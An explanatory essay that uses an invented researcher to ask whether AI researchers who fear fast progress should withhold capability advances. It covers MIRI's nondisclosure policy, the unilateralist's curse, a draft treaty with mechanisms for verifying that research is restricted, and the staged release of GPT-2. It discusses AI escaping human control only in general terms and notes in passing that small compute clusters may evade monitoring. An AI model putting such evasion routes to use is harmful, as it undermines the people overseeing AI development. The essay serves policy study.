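# Should researchers who think AI research is dangerous refrain from publishing advances, and can they be experts if they do?

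## The two questions and the terms they need

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that making AI systems more capable is dangerous, and some of those fear that it could lead to human extinction. Like nuclear physicists, cryptographers and biologists before them, they have to decide what to do with a result that could cause harm once other people have it. They also have a problem of reputation, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and a scientist who withholds results has less evidence of what she knows. People tend to argue about both problems at once, and an invented case helps to separate them.

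Suppose a researcher called Ruth finds a new way to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Her method reaches the same quality with 30% less computing power. A company that used to spend $100 million on computing for a model could now spend $70 million, but a company with rivals would probably keep its budget and train as though it had about 43% more computing power (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Ruth believes that faster AI progress is dangerous, and so far she has described the method only in her own notes.

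The case is plausible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common data-centre chip. That is more than a hobbyist owns, but a small team could get it. Scher also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. So Ruth cannot be sure that her 30% would hold for the biggest models, and she would need far more computing power than she has to find out.

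### Conduct and standing

Whether Ruth should publish is a question about conduct. The answer depends on the effects of publishing: who would use the method, how soon somebody else would find it anyway, and whether anyone could use it to make AI safer.

If Ruth does not publish, why should anyone treat her as an expert? This is a question about her standing, and the answer depends on what she knows and how other people could tell.

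The two questions can have different answers. Ruth may know more about training models than almost anyone alive and still be wrong to keep quiet, because another group will post the same trick in two months. Or she may be right to keep quiet, and outsiders may be unable to tell her from someone who never found anything.

The two questions are still linked. If researchers are right to refrain from publishing advances, then a test of expertise that counts publications penalises those who do, especially those who had the most to withhold. Critics of human cloning don't face a similar test, since nobody expects them to have cloned a human.

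Partnership on AI, a non-profit that convenes companies, academics and civil-society groups, lists this loss of credit among the things that could go wrong with cautious publishing. A researcher who holds back a discovery because she worries about misuse may have no way to register it as hers. Partnership on AI also proposes remedies. Ruth could publish a cryptographic hash of her paper, a short string of characters computed from the text that nobody can practically turn back into the text. If she releases the paper years later, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that she had the result when she published the hash. She could also submit the paper to a journal or conference, ask for a delay after acceptance, and show employers a log of accepted but unpublished work.

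These would help somewhat. A hash fixes the date of a result but doesn't show whether it is any good, and it is useful only if the paper eventually comes out. An accepted but delayed paper is better evidence because reviewers have read it, though Ruth has had to show it to them. Partnership on AI also worries about the opposite abuse, in which a company protects its intellectual property and calls this responsibility. Anyone can claim to be withholding results, so the claim doesn't prove that they have knowledge or are acting on conscience.

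### Four terms

Ruth's method is a *capability advance*, which is a result that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power, data or labour. Hers is the second kind, since a larger budget could achieve anything it does. Scher explains that people who fear fast progress care about such savings because AI progress depends primarily on computing power, data and algorithms. If governments limited only computing power, progress would continue through data and algorithms.

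Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts capability researchers, who demonstrate what a system can do, with safety researchers, who have to show what nobody can make it do. Their aims are clearly different, but their work overlaps in practice. Ruth's method, for example, would also make safety experiments cheaper.

*Dual-use research* is research done for a legitimate purpose whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. The term comes up most often in the life sciences, where many researchers may not recognise the dual-use potential of their own work, as the World Health Organization notes in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). Taken literally, the term covers so much science that regulators have to narrow it. The White House's 2013 rules on "dual use research of concern", for example, focused on 15 agents and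 toxins and seven categories of study, according to Research Professional News' *Dual use research policy focuses on 15 agents and toxins* (2013). AI research has no obvious equivalent of that list of agents and toxins.

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and his paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it broadly enough to include film spoilers as well as bomb designs. In many cases, he writes, the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because information often does more good than harm and ignorance has its own dangers. So even if Ruth's method is an information hazard, whether to publish it remains an open question.

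*Publication restraint* means withholding, delaying, redacting or limiting access to a result because publishing it could cause harm. Because the definition includes the reason, a company that hides a training method to stay ahead of its competitors is not practising restraint in this sense, even if the effect on everyone else is the same. Restraint also comes in degrees. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian non-profit where Scher works, made non-disclosure the default for its research. Partnership on AI describes several milder options. Ruth could publish on a date fixed in advance, release the work in steps and watch what happens between them, share it only with people she trusts, or wait until another group is about to publish something similar.

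### What there is to disclose

"Publish or don't" is also too coarse because a research result has parts, and Ruth can release some without the others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that different parts help different people. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to have found it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on which parts are disclosed.

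| What a researcher can disclose | In Ruth's case | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | "Training can cost 30% less" | Strong groups, who learn that a search will pay |
| How capable a system is | Test scores of a model trained her way | Anyone deciding where to put effort, including regulators |
| The method | A paper explaining the change | Groups that could use the idea but had not found it |
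| The code and data | A working training program and its data | Less skilled groups, who could not rebuild it from the paper |
| The trained model | The file of numbers that training produces | People who cannot afford to train a model |

The top row may not be as harmless as it looks. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, where a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. He adds that sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to try it and succeed. So Ruth could give away a lot in one sentence at a conference dinner.

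Disclosing how capable a system is raises a similar difficulty. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models can enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level. It called this finding a potential attention hazard, Bostrom's term for the risk of pointing people towards something dangerous even when it is already known. The researchers published the finding because they thought concealing it would leave policymakers with an outdated picture of the risk, but they left out any operational detail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes testing a system for dangerous capabilities from methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of it, which could be sensitive to share.

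Where the danger lies depends on what the researcher fears. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger trained versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. For Ruth, the danger lies instead in her training method, which may be short enough to describe in a paragraph. A modest model trained with it would be no more dangerous than any other modest model, and she could probably release one without revealing how she made it.

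Withholding part of a piece of research doesn't always keep that part secret. In one of Partnership on AI's scenarios, an organisation publishes only what it judges to be safe, but a student reverse-engineers the rest and makes it public.

### Three feared harms

People who argue for restraint have at least three different harms in mind.

The familiar danger is deliberate misuse, in which someone uses a published result to hurt others, for example by running a fraud or making a weapon.

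With accidents, nobody intends the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released on computer networks. He thought it was harmless, but it proved far more virulent than he expected. They note that an accident, unlike misuse, may come from a fault in the technology, which researchers can repair, and it may make sense to delay publication until they have done so.

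Ruth fears that her method will speed up the race to systems more capable than people know how to control. This could happen without a malicious user or a defect in the method. Even if every company that adopts it is law-abiding and careful by ordinary standards, together they will reach such systems sooner and have less time to learn how to control them. If every laboratory gets Ruth's 30%, none of them gains on the others. Bostrom describes much the same logic with weapons. A country that is already far ahead may gain no lasting lead by inventing the next generation early, because its secrets leak and both sides then develop more destructive arms faster.

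This is also the most disputed of the three. Someone who doubts that AI systems will ever escape human control, or thinks the companies will solve the problem as they go, will not consider a 30% saving dangerous.

Most norms for dual-use research were written to address misuse. The 2013 American rules defined research of concern by its potential for misuse in ways that threaten public health, safety or national security. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their main analysis to direct, intentional use of a technology, treat accidents in an appendix, and set aside wider effects of a technology's spread, such as military instability. Even misuse is poorly measured. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that conduct research themselves, reports that no public benchmark yet measures whether such systems help attackers or defenders more.

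Biology policy now covers more than misuse. In the foreword to WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), the organisation's chief scientist names accidents and inadvertent misuse alongside deliberate misuse. In July 2026 the US government replaced its earlier dual-use policies with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which defines biosafety (unintentional exposure and release) separately from biosecurity (theft and misuse). It also includes an information hazard among the possible harms. But the new policy works mainly by barring federal funds from experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. On publication, it does little more than suggest that editors "could consider" stricter review of some manuscripts.

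None of this gives Ruth much guidance. A researcher following rules against misuse asks who would attack with the result, whether defenders could prepare in time, and whether she could vet the recipients. Ruth has no particular attacker in mind, and no software patch would slow a race. The recipients who worry her most are large, reputable AI companies, which would pass any vetting she could devise. The nearest category in Bostrom's catalogue is the "development hazard", where progress in a field produces capabilities that lead to harm, whether or not anyone has an enemy. He names the category but offers no rule for deciding what to publish.

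### Why open posting made the question sharp

The matter is more pressing in AI because its researchers are unusually open. Partnership on AI counts among the field's major successes the move to open-access outlets such as arXiv, a website where researchers post papers free of charge, usually before peer review. They made this move against considerable pressure to stay with traditional closed journals. Navaie adds the shared public benchmarks and the habit of releasing code and data. These customs let others check results and build on them quickly. They also let Ruth publish without an editor's approval, which a virologist often needs. She can post her method this afternoon, competitors can be testing it by the weekend, and she cannot take it back. If she posts nothing, she breaks with what her colleagues regard as ordinary good behaviour, and she has no paper, code or citations to show anyone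 who asks what she has done.

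## The case that those who judge the work hazardous should not publish it

Ruth thinks that faster AI progress is dangerous, and she has found a way to make it faster. Many people who share her fear think that is reason enough not to publish the method.

### Harm and complicity

A single method could be worth months or even years of progress in AI. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability to a third every year. At that rate, Ruth's 30% saving is worth about four months of progress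 (ln(1/0.7) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.32 years). The draft also cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is worth around two years of progress.

Posting the method would bring dangerous systems less than four months closer, since somebody else might soon find it anyway and companies also need chips and data. But even a small effect would give Ruth reason to worry. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. If publishing raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive, and few papers do enough good to outweigh that.

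The one-in-a-million figure is invented, though, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. Ruth can't even be sure whether publishing would raise or lower the risk. Her method would also make safety experiments cheaper, and if that lowered the risk by one in a million, the same calculation would favour publishing. People who favour restraint come down against publishing because they also believe that safety research is far behind and mainly needs time. If they are right, anything that speeds everybody up is bad on balance.

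The argument from complicity doesn't depend on these estimates. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. If Ruth signed and then posts her method, she is doing what she asked others to stop doing. Someone who refuses to work in a weapons factory doesn't usually change his mind on hearing that the factory can hire a replacement, and Ruth can likewise refuse to publish even if someone else would.

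Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the AI race because he believes it would happen without him. If everyone who fears the outcome reasons this way, they will do much of the work themselves. And when Ruth calls for a halt, a company can point to her paper in reply.

Ruth could answer that it is consistent to want a rule for everyone and decline to follow it alone. A motorist may favour a lower speed limit and still keep up with the traffic until the law changes. But the comparison is too favourable to her, because keeping up with the traffic doesn't make it any faster, while publishing her paper would speed up AI research.

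### MIRI's policy of private research

Ruth at least knows what her method does, but researchers who work on more basic ideas may not know what those ideas will lead to. This worry led MIRI to adopt a policy in 2018 of keeping most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Bostrom's usual advice on information hazards was to carry on as if they did not exist, but MIRI's policy put the burden of proof on those who wanted to publish.

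MIRI was trying to understand how anyone could aim a very capable AI system at a chosen task, which is part of the alignment problem. Soares described the work as "deconfusion", meaning getting to the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He used two pieces of mathematics to explain why success might be either harmless or dangerous.

Computers normally round numbers as they calculate, so the square root of 2 comes out as something like 1.4142, with a small error. In interval arithmetic, the computer instead keeps a lower and an upper bound, say 1.4142 and 1.4143, and the true answer is certain to lie between them. Working out how to do this takes careful thought, but it won't speed up any calculation. People use it only to be sure that the error is no bigger than they assumed. Soares wrote that if MIRI's ideas turned out to be like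 interval arithmetic, it would be best to spread them as widely as possible.

Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. This is true even though probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. If a theory of alignment played a similar role, it might show people how to build more capable systems, and the benefit of publishing it would be much less clear.

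Soares thought it was very hard to predict which other ideas an insight might unlock, since they could follow five or ten years later. So he argued for caution and "potentially very long delays". MIRI's history supports his view that such predictions are hard. Its founders set it up in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within a few years one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had decided that this assumption was completely wrong.

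The argument has no obvious stopping point. Almost any deep idea might eventually contribute to AI, and a cautious enough mathematician could have used the same reasoning to hide probability theory, which would have deprived the world of insurance and clinical trials. Soares recommended delay rather than permanent secrecy, and he accepted that useful findings would eventually have to be released. But he offered no test for when the delay should end, and only hoped that MIRI would later be better able to judge.

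He thought the worry would matter less if existing methods were about to produce AI that could match people generally, because MIRI's abstract ideas would have little time to influence those methods. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about how near such AI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was close.

The policy was also meant to help researchers think more freely. Many of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas that might have dangerous uses, because working out the implications of each one took so much effort. When MIRI held "closed" retreats, where everybody knew that nothing could be shared outside without a long and irritating process, people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Under the new policy, researchers could develop an idea and discuss it with colleagues, then consider its safety when someone wanted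 to publish it. Soares thought this was a better time to examine their fears, even those that turned out to be silly.

This is plausible, but the only evidence is what the researchers said about themselves. People at a retreat also have fewer interruptions and no papers to polish, either of which might explain a good week. Soares listed some of these benefits separately, writing that researchers could concentrate on new results if they spent less effort explaining half-formed ideas and defending them to a wide audience. He compared MIRI's work to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which ran to hundreds of pages and which most scientists could reasonably skip until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

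These reasons for privacy have nothing to do with harm, so they don't support publication restraint as such. They also weaken the case that MIRI's work was hazardous. Soares observed that machine-learning researchers weren't using MIRI's earlier theories, such as logical induction, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If hardly anyone would use the next theory either, publishing it would do little good, but probably also little harm, at least for some years.

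Soares acknowledged that he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work was worth supporting. MIRI would also get less feedback from outsiders and give them less help, and secrecy would bring awkward conversations and extra administration. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment, and Soares was not very worried about outsiders progressing more slowly, but he thought the remaining costs would "probably be paid in full". MIRI could accept these drawbacks in 2018 because money had become less of a constraint. Ruth has no endowment, and not publishing could leave her without a job in the field.

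### What came of the policy

In December 2020 Soares announced that the research push had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the research to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in early 2024 it announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research from then on. By then it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and the public and policymakers had been more willing to listen to warnings than it had expected.

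It would be unfair to blame the secrecy for this. MIRI's own staff considered the work blue-sky research, and most such research fails whether or not anyone publishes it. But in 2018 Soares expected the policy to speed up the research significantly, and the research ended without the breakthrough he hoped for. Because MIRI had kept the technical details to itself, outsiders couldn't tell whether someone else might have rescued the ideas or whether they contained anything dangerous, and they couldn't easily learn from the failure.

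MIRI's later strategy shows that a person can withhold methods without withholding opinions. Its staff wanted to tell as many people as possible how they saw the danger, and they regarded candour about it as a good default. Ruth could likewise warn newspaper readers and legislators about fast algorithmic progress without mentioning her method, though she might have trouble explaining how she knows.

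### The unilateralist's curse

So far Ruth has been the only person with her method. If several groups have found it, any one of them can release it and the others can't take it back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want only the common good and can each do something that would significantly affect the rest. They show that if each acts on her own judgment, somebody will act more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

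Suppose that ten groups have Ruth's method and that publishing it would do harm. Each group is careful and well-meaning, and independently has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. Because it takes only one group to publish, the decision falls to whichever group most underestimates the danger. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty groups, it would be 88%.

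As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone, and consider three models for putting it into practice. A vote would be one simple way to defer to the group. In the table, each group again has a 10% chance of misjudging the result, whether or not the result is hazardous.

| Who must favour publishing | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a useful result stays hidden |
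|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Six of the ten | About 1 in 6,800 | About 1 in 610 |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

If every group had a veto, the curse would work in reverse, and the most frightened group would decide for everyone. A majority vote reduces both problems. But these figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because AI researchers read the same papers and often used to work together. If all ten groups were always wrong together, the chance of error would be 10% under any of the rules.

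Voting also works badly when most people are wrong. Suppose ten engineers have evidence that a widely used AI system is unsafe. Disclosing it would be useful, but each engineer has only a 10% chance of seeing this, and the others sincerely believe that going public would cause needless panic. If any of them can speak up alone, the warning comes out 65% of the time. If six must agree, it comes out about once in 6,800 cases. Requiring a majority protects the world from an overconfident publisher, but it would also silence a lone critic who is right.

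One could limit the principle to results that people could use to do harm and that nobody could take back. This would cover Ruth's method but not most warnings. Some cases would be hard to classify, since evidence of what a dangerous system can do may also attract people who want to use it. Still, a warning that a system is unsafe is usually easy to tell apart from instructions for training a better one.

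Deferring to others is also awkward for Ruth because she can't ask nine groups what they think of her method without telling them something about it. If she suspects that they already have it and have kept quiet, their silence is some evidence that she should too, but companies also keep quiet to protect their profits. She would also have to choose which group to defer to. Most AI researchers publish, so if she deferred to the whole field, she would probably post the paper. People who favour restraint can answer that the curse is about actions that one person can force on everybody else. If ten groups have the method and Ruth stays silent, she forces nothing on the other nine. But if she is the only one who has it, her silence does force a decision on everybody else.

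### When only the cautious stop

An obvious objection is that Ruth's silence will hardly matter. The companies have thousands of other researchers, and most of them do not share her worries.

Scher and colleagues largely agree, arguing that if only cautious actors stop, others will continue towards superintelligence. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next contender caught up. One researcher who withholds work can therefore expect to gain very little time.

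They answer that restraint has to bind everyone. The treaty they drafted would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think that limits on computing would not last without it. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and two after another to keep the same protection. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers. An advance like the transformer could undo years of work with little warning, and a different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start.

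Under Article VIII of the draft, governments would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and training methods designed to escape monitoring. A new international body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to prevent. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

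Under the fourth paragraph of Article VIII, the part most relevant to Ruth, countries must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and the forms of help listed include funding, teaching and publishing. The drafters therefore treat publishing a dangerous result as a way of taking part in the work, much as the argument from complicity does. It is less certain whether Ruth's method would count, because the restriction covers methods that "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to develop such systems, and officials would have to decide whether a 30% reduction is dramatic. If she had found the method by accident, Article IX would have her country set up a secure channel through which she could report it.

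A treaty like this would settle the question for Ruth, but none is in force, and the drafters wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist. Their argument might still give her a reason to abstain in the meantime. They suggest that countries could start with the publication and funding of research, and that pushing dangerous work outside accepted social norms would probably have an effect. People who refuse to publish before the law requires it could help create a norm against dangerous work, though the drafters offer little evidence that norms form this way.

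Governments would also need a way to check that their rivals were complying. In June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 possible mechanisms. The familiar ones include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and intelligence gathering. More intrusive ones include sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' computers and official review of papers before publication. It helps that the relevant population is small, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

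A secret data centre would be the hardest thing to find. Scher considers small clusters of chips effectively undetectable, and they are large enough for many useful experiments. AI systems that could do the research themselves would also be easier to copy and hide than human experts. He warns that governments could use these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and he is uncertain how easy verification would be.

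A ban would be easier to enforce on publishing than on research. Inspectors could find Ruth's published work with a search engine, but a state laboratory working in secret would publish nothing. A ban that worked only on publication would still slow the spread of ideas, but it would stop the people who are open about their results while the covert projects that most worried the drafters continued.

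### The hydrogen bomb article

In the United States, a ban on publication would also have to survive court challenges. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined how judges might treat a law that classified AI research as the government classifies nuclear secrets. They consider such a policy sound, but conclude that it would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a government ban imposed before publication. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision to let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

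Mark and Scher expect courts to protect some parts of Ruth's work more than others. People write training algorithms, discuss them and teach them to students, so the constitutional right to free speech probably covers them. The file of numbers that makes up a trained model is closer to a set of instructions for a machine and probably isn't protected. The government could therefore control the release of models more easily, using a licensing system with clear standards and a right of appeal. But licensing models would do little to contain a dangerous method that can be described in a paragraph.

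The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), which a federal district court in Wisconsin heard after the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, maintained that everything in it was already public. The government replied that the article contained ideas nobody had published together before, and the physicist Hans Bethe testified in writing that the public literature did not reveal the design it described.

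Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb faster. He gave an example from the late 1930s, when a French team left an important part of the chain reaction out of its equations and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. The idea seemed elementary once somebody had pointed it out, and the same might be true of Ruth's method.

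Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Because of this "disparity of risk", he ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts.

People who want to restrict AI research similarly weigh a loss of openness against a loss of everything. The weakness of this comparison is that anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe can use it. Warren had more than a description, because hydrogen bombs existed and governments had tested them. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, point out that AI had not been shown to cause comparable destruction. They found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential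 one, and they think courts would uphold a restraint on AI research only if the government had hard evidence.

The Progressive case is also a weak precedent, because no higher court ruled on it. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restrictions on the magazine lasted six months and nineteen days. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an online account from Middle Tennessee State University, records that other newspapers published the secret in the meantime, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979.

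This law doesn't stop Ruth from keeping quiet, because the constitution limits what the government can forbid and doesn't oblige anyone to publish. The Federation of American Scientists urged the two sides in 1979 to settle out of court and warned that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, could produce the same conflict. Warren was impressed by the idea of a settlement, but a voluntary one needs the consent of whoever holds the information, and The Progressive had already turned down the government's offer to rewrite the article without the restricted parts.

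## The case for open publication

Researchers who want Ruth to post her method usually begin with how science corrects its mistakes. In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton described a norm of communal ownership, under which findings belong to the whole scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. He regarded secrecy as its opposite. He also thought scientists should examine every claim sceptically, which they can't do with a claim nobody has shown them.

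Ruth's 30% saving needs this kind of scrutiny. She may have tuned her own method for weeks and compared it with a standard method she barely tuned, in which case some of the saving isn't real. A sceptical student with the paper and the code might find that out in a few days, but if nobody checks, Ruth could spend ten years keeping a method secret that doesn't work.

Defenders of openness also argue that outsiders who can study a dangerous result will build protections against it, and that secrecy concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to do the research privately. They doubt that researchers are good judges of how dangerous their own work is. The field's first big public argument about openness came in 2019, over OpenAI's text generator GPT-2.

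### What OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), listed ways people might abuse such systems, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it.

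OpenAI published most of the method behind GPT-2. It announced that the model was a direct scale-up of an earlier one, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. Releasing the rest would mainly have saved other people the work and expense of training their own models.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it wasn't sure it was the right one. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions in steps and sharing the biggest ones with selected partners. The last step came on 5 November, according to the technology news site Synced (2019).

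| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

### The objections

Academics who worked on language were mostly annoyed. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract press coverage, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt.

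Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chip-maker Nvidia, was more worried about who would lose access. She told The Verge that the decision had "put academics at a big disadvantage", because most of them couldn't afford the computing to rebuild the model. A government running propaganda campaigns could easily afford it. In her view, OpenAI was keeping the model from people who would study it and doing little to stop people who would abuse it. The digital-rights group EFF also wanted academics to have the full model, and warned of an arms race between corporate giants. It pointed out that other researchers had already built a great deal on BERT, a comparable model that Google had released less than six months earlier.

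Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, doubted that OpenAI's model was dangerous. He told The Verge that people make a lot of misinformation by copying and pasting bits of other stories, so the quality of their prose rarely holds them back. Spam filters also look at a sender's internet address and recent activity, which better writing can't disguise. He didn't think OpenAI had spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous.

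Miles Brundage, who studied the social effects of AI at OpenAI, replied that the laboratory had consulted outside experts and was worried about a broader class of systems as well as GPT-2. He conceded that it should have distinguished more clearly between the two concerns. He also pointed out that releasing the model would be irreversible. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), his colleague Dario Amodei called social media a cautionary tale because the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered that they might be changing public discourse.

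Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made a careful case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but people who know about Photoshop are much harder to fool with it, and Zhang expected them to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way. He accepted that sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should stay closed, and that a deceptive one might justify a short delay with a fixed end date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

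Zhang also thought that outsiders must be able to check extraordinary claims. His own article linked to the wrong page of GPT-2's unselected output. After Alec Radford, one of the model's creators, pointed this out, Zhang corrected the article to say that the raw samples were much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked ones. OpenAI had published the samples, so they could settle this without the release of the full model.

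Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, objected more to OpenAI regulating itself than to its secrecy. In *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), he and two colleagues called this self-regulation "rather limited". Users had quickly adapted the small version of GPT-2 to new purposes, such as completing programmers' code, and a student using computing power from Google had reportedly reproduced the full model, though he kept his copy private for much the same reasons as OpenAI. They concluded that self-regulation was inadequate given the norms among people who make such models, a view that is also compatible with wanting the law to require more secrecy.

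### Grover

In May 2019, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model that could both write fake news and detect it. They argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that if researchers kept such generators private, people would have little recourse against attackers who built their own.

Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover team, explained the model's release in *Why We Released Grover* (2019). Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92–97% accuracy, and it flagged GPT-2's articles with 96% accuracy without training on them. Zellers thought neither model wrote well enough to do much damage. But the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist would probably build something bigger, and defenders needed to study the strongest generator available first. He considered letting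 researchers query the model without giving them its weights (the trained parameters), but he expected this would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder research on defences.

Although the Grover team argued for the opposite of what OpenAI had done, its own release was quite similar. It published its code and smaller models, but at first it gave the largest model only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 groups received it. OpenAI cited the team as an example of others adopting staged release. Zellers and his Grover colleagues released the largest model to everyone some months later, after several other large models had come out. Zellers was uneasy about having set the rules for applicants unilaterally, and noted that the next group might choose different ones.

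### Two students and $50,000

In late August 2019, within days of OpenAI releasing a half-size version of GPT-2, two Brown University master's students published their own copy of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues stressed in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that the students had no prior experience in language modelling. Like OpenAI, the students collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted for, and they adapted the Grover team's published code, changing few of its settings. OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned its data, and the students' attempts to contact GPT-2's creators failed, but their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices.

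By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-size model. It took only one more group to end the secrecy by releasing one, much as Bostrom and his colleagues would expect from the unilateralist's curse. The Grover team had withheld its own largest model, but it inadvertently helped the students release their full-size replica of GPT-2 by publishing code they used.

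The students thought they were helping defenders. Vanya Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Their dataset also proved useful, and people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

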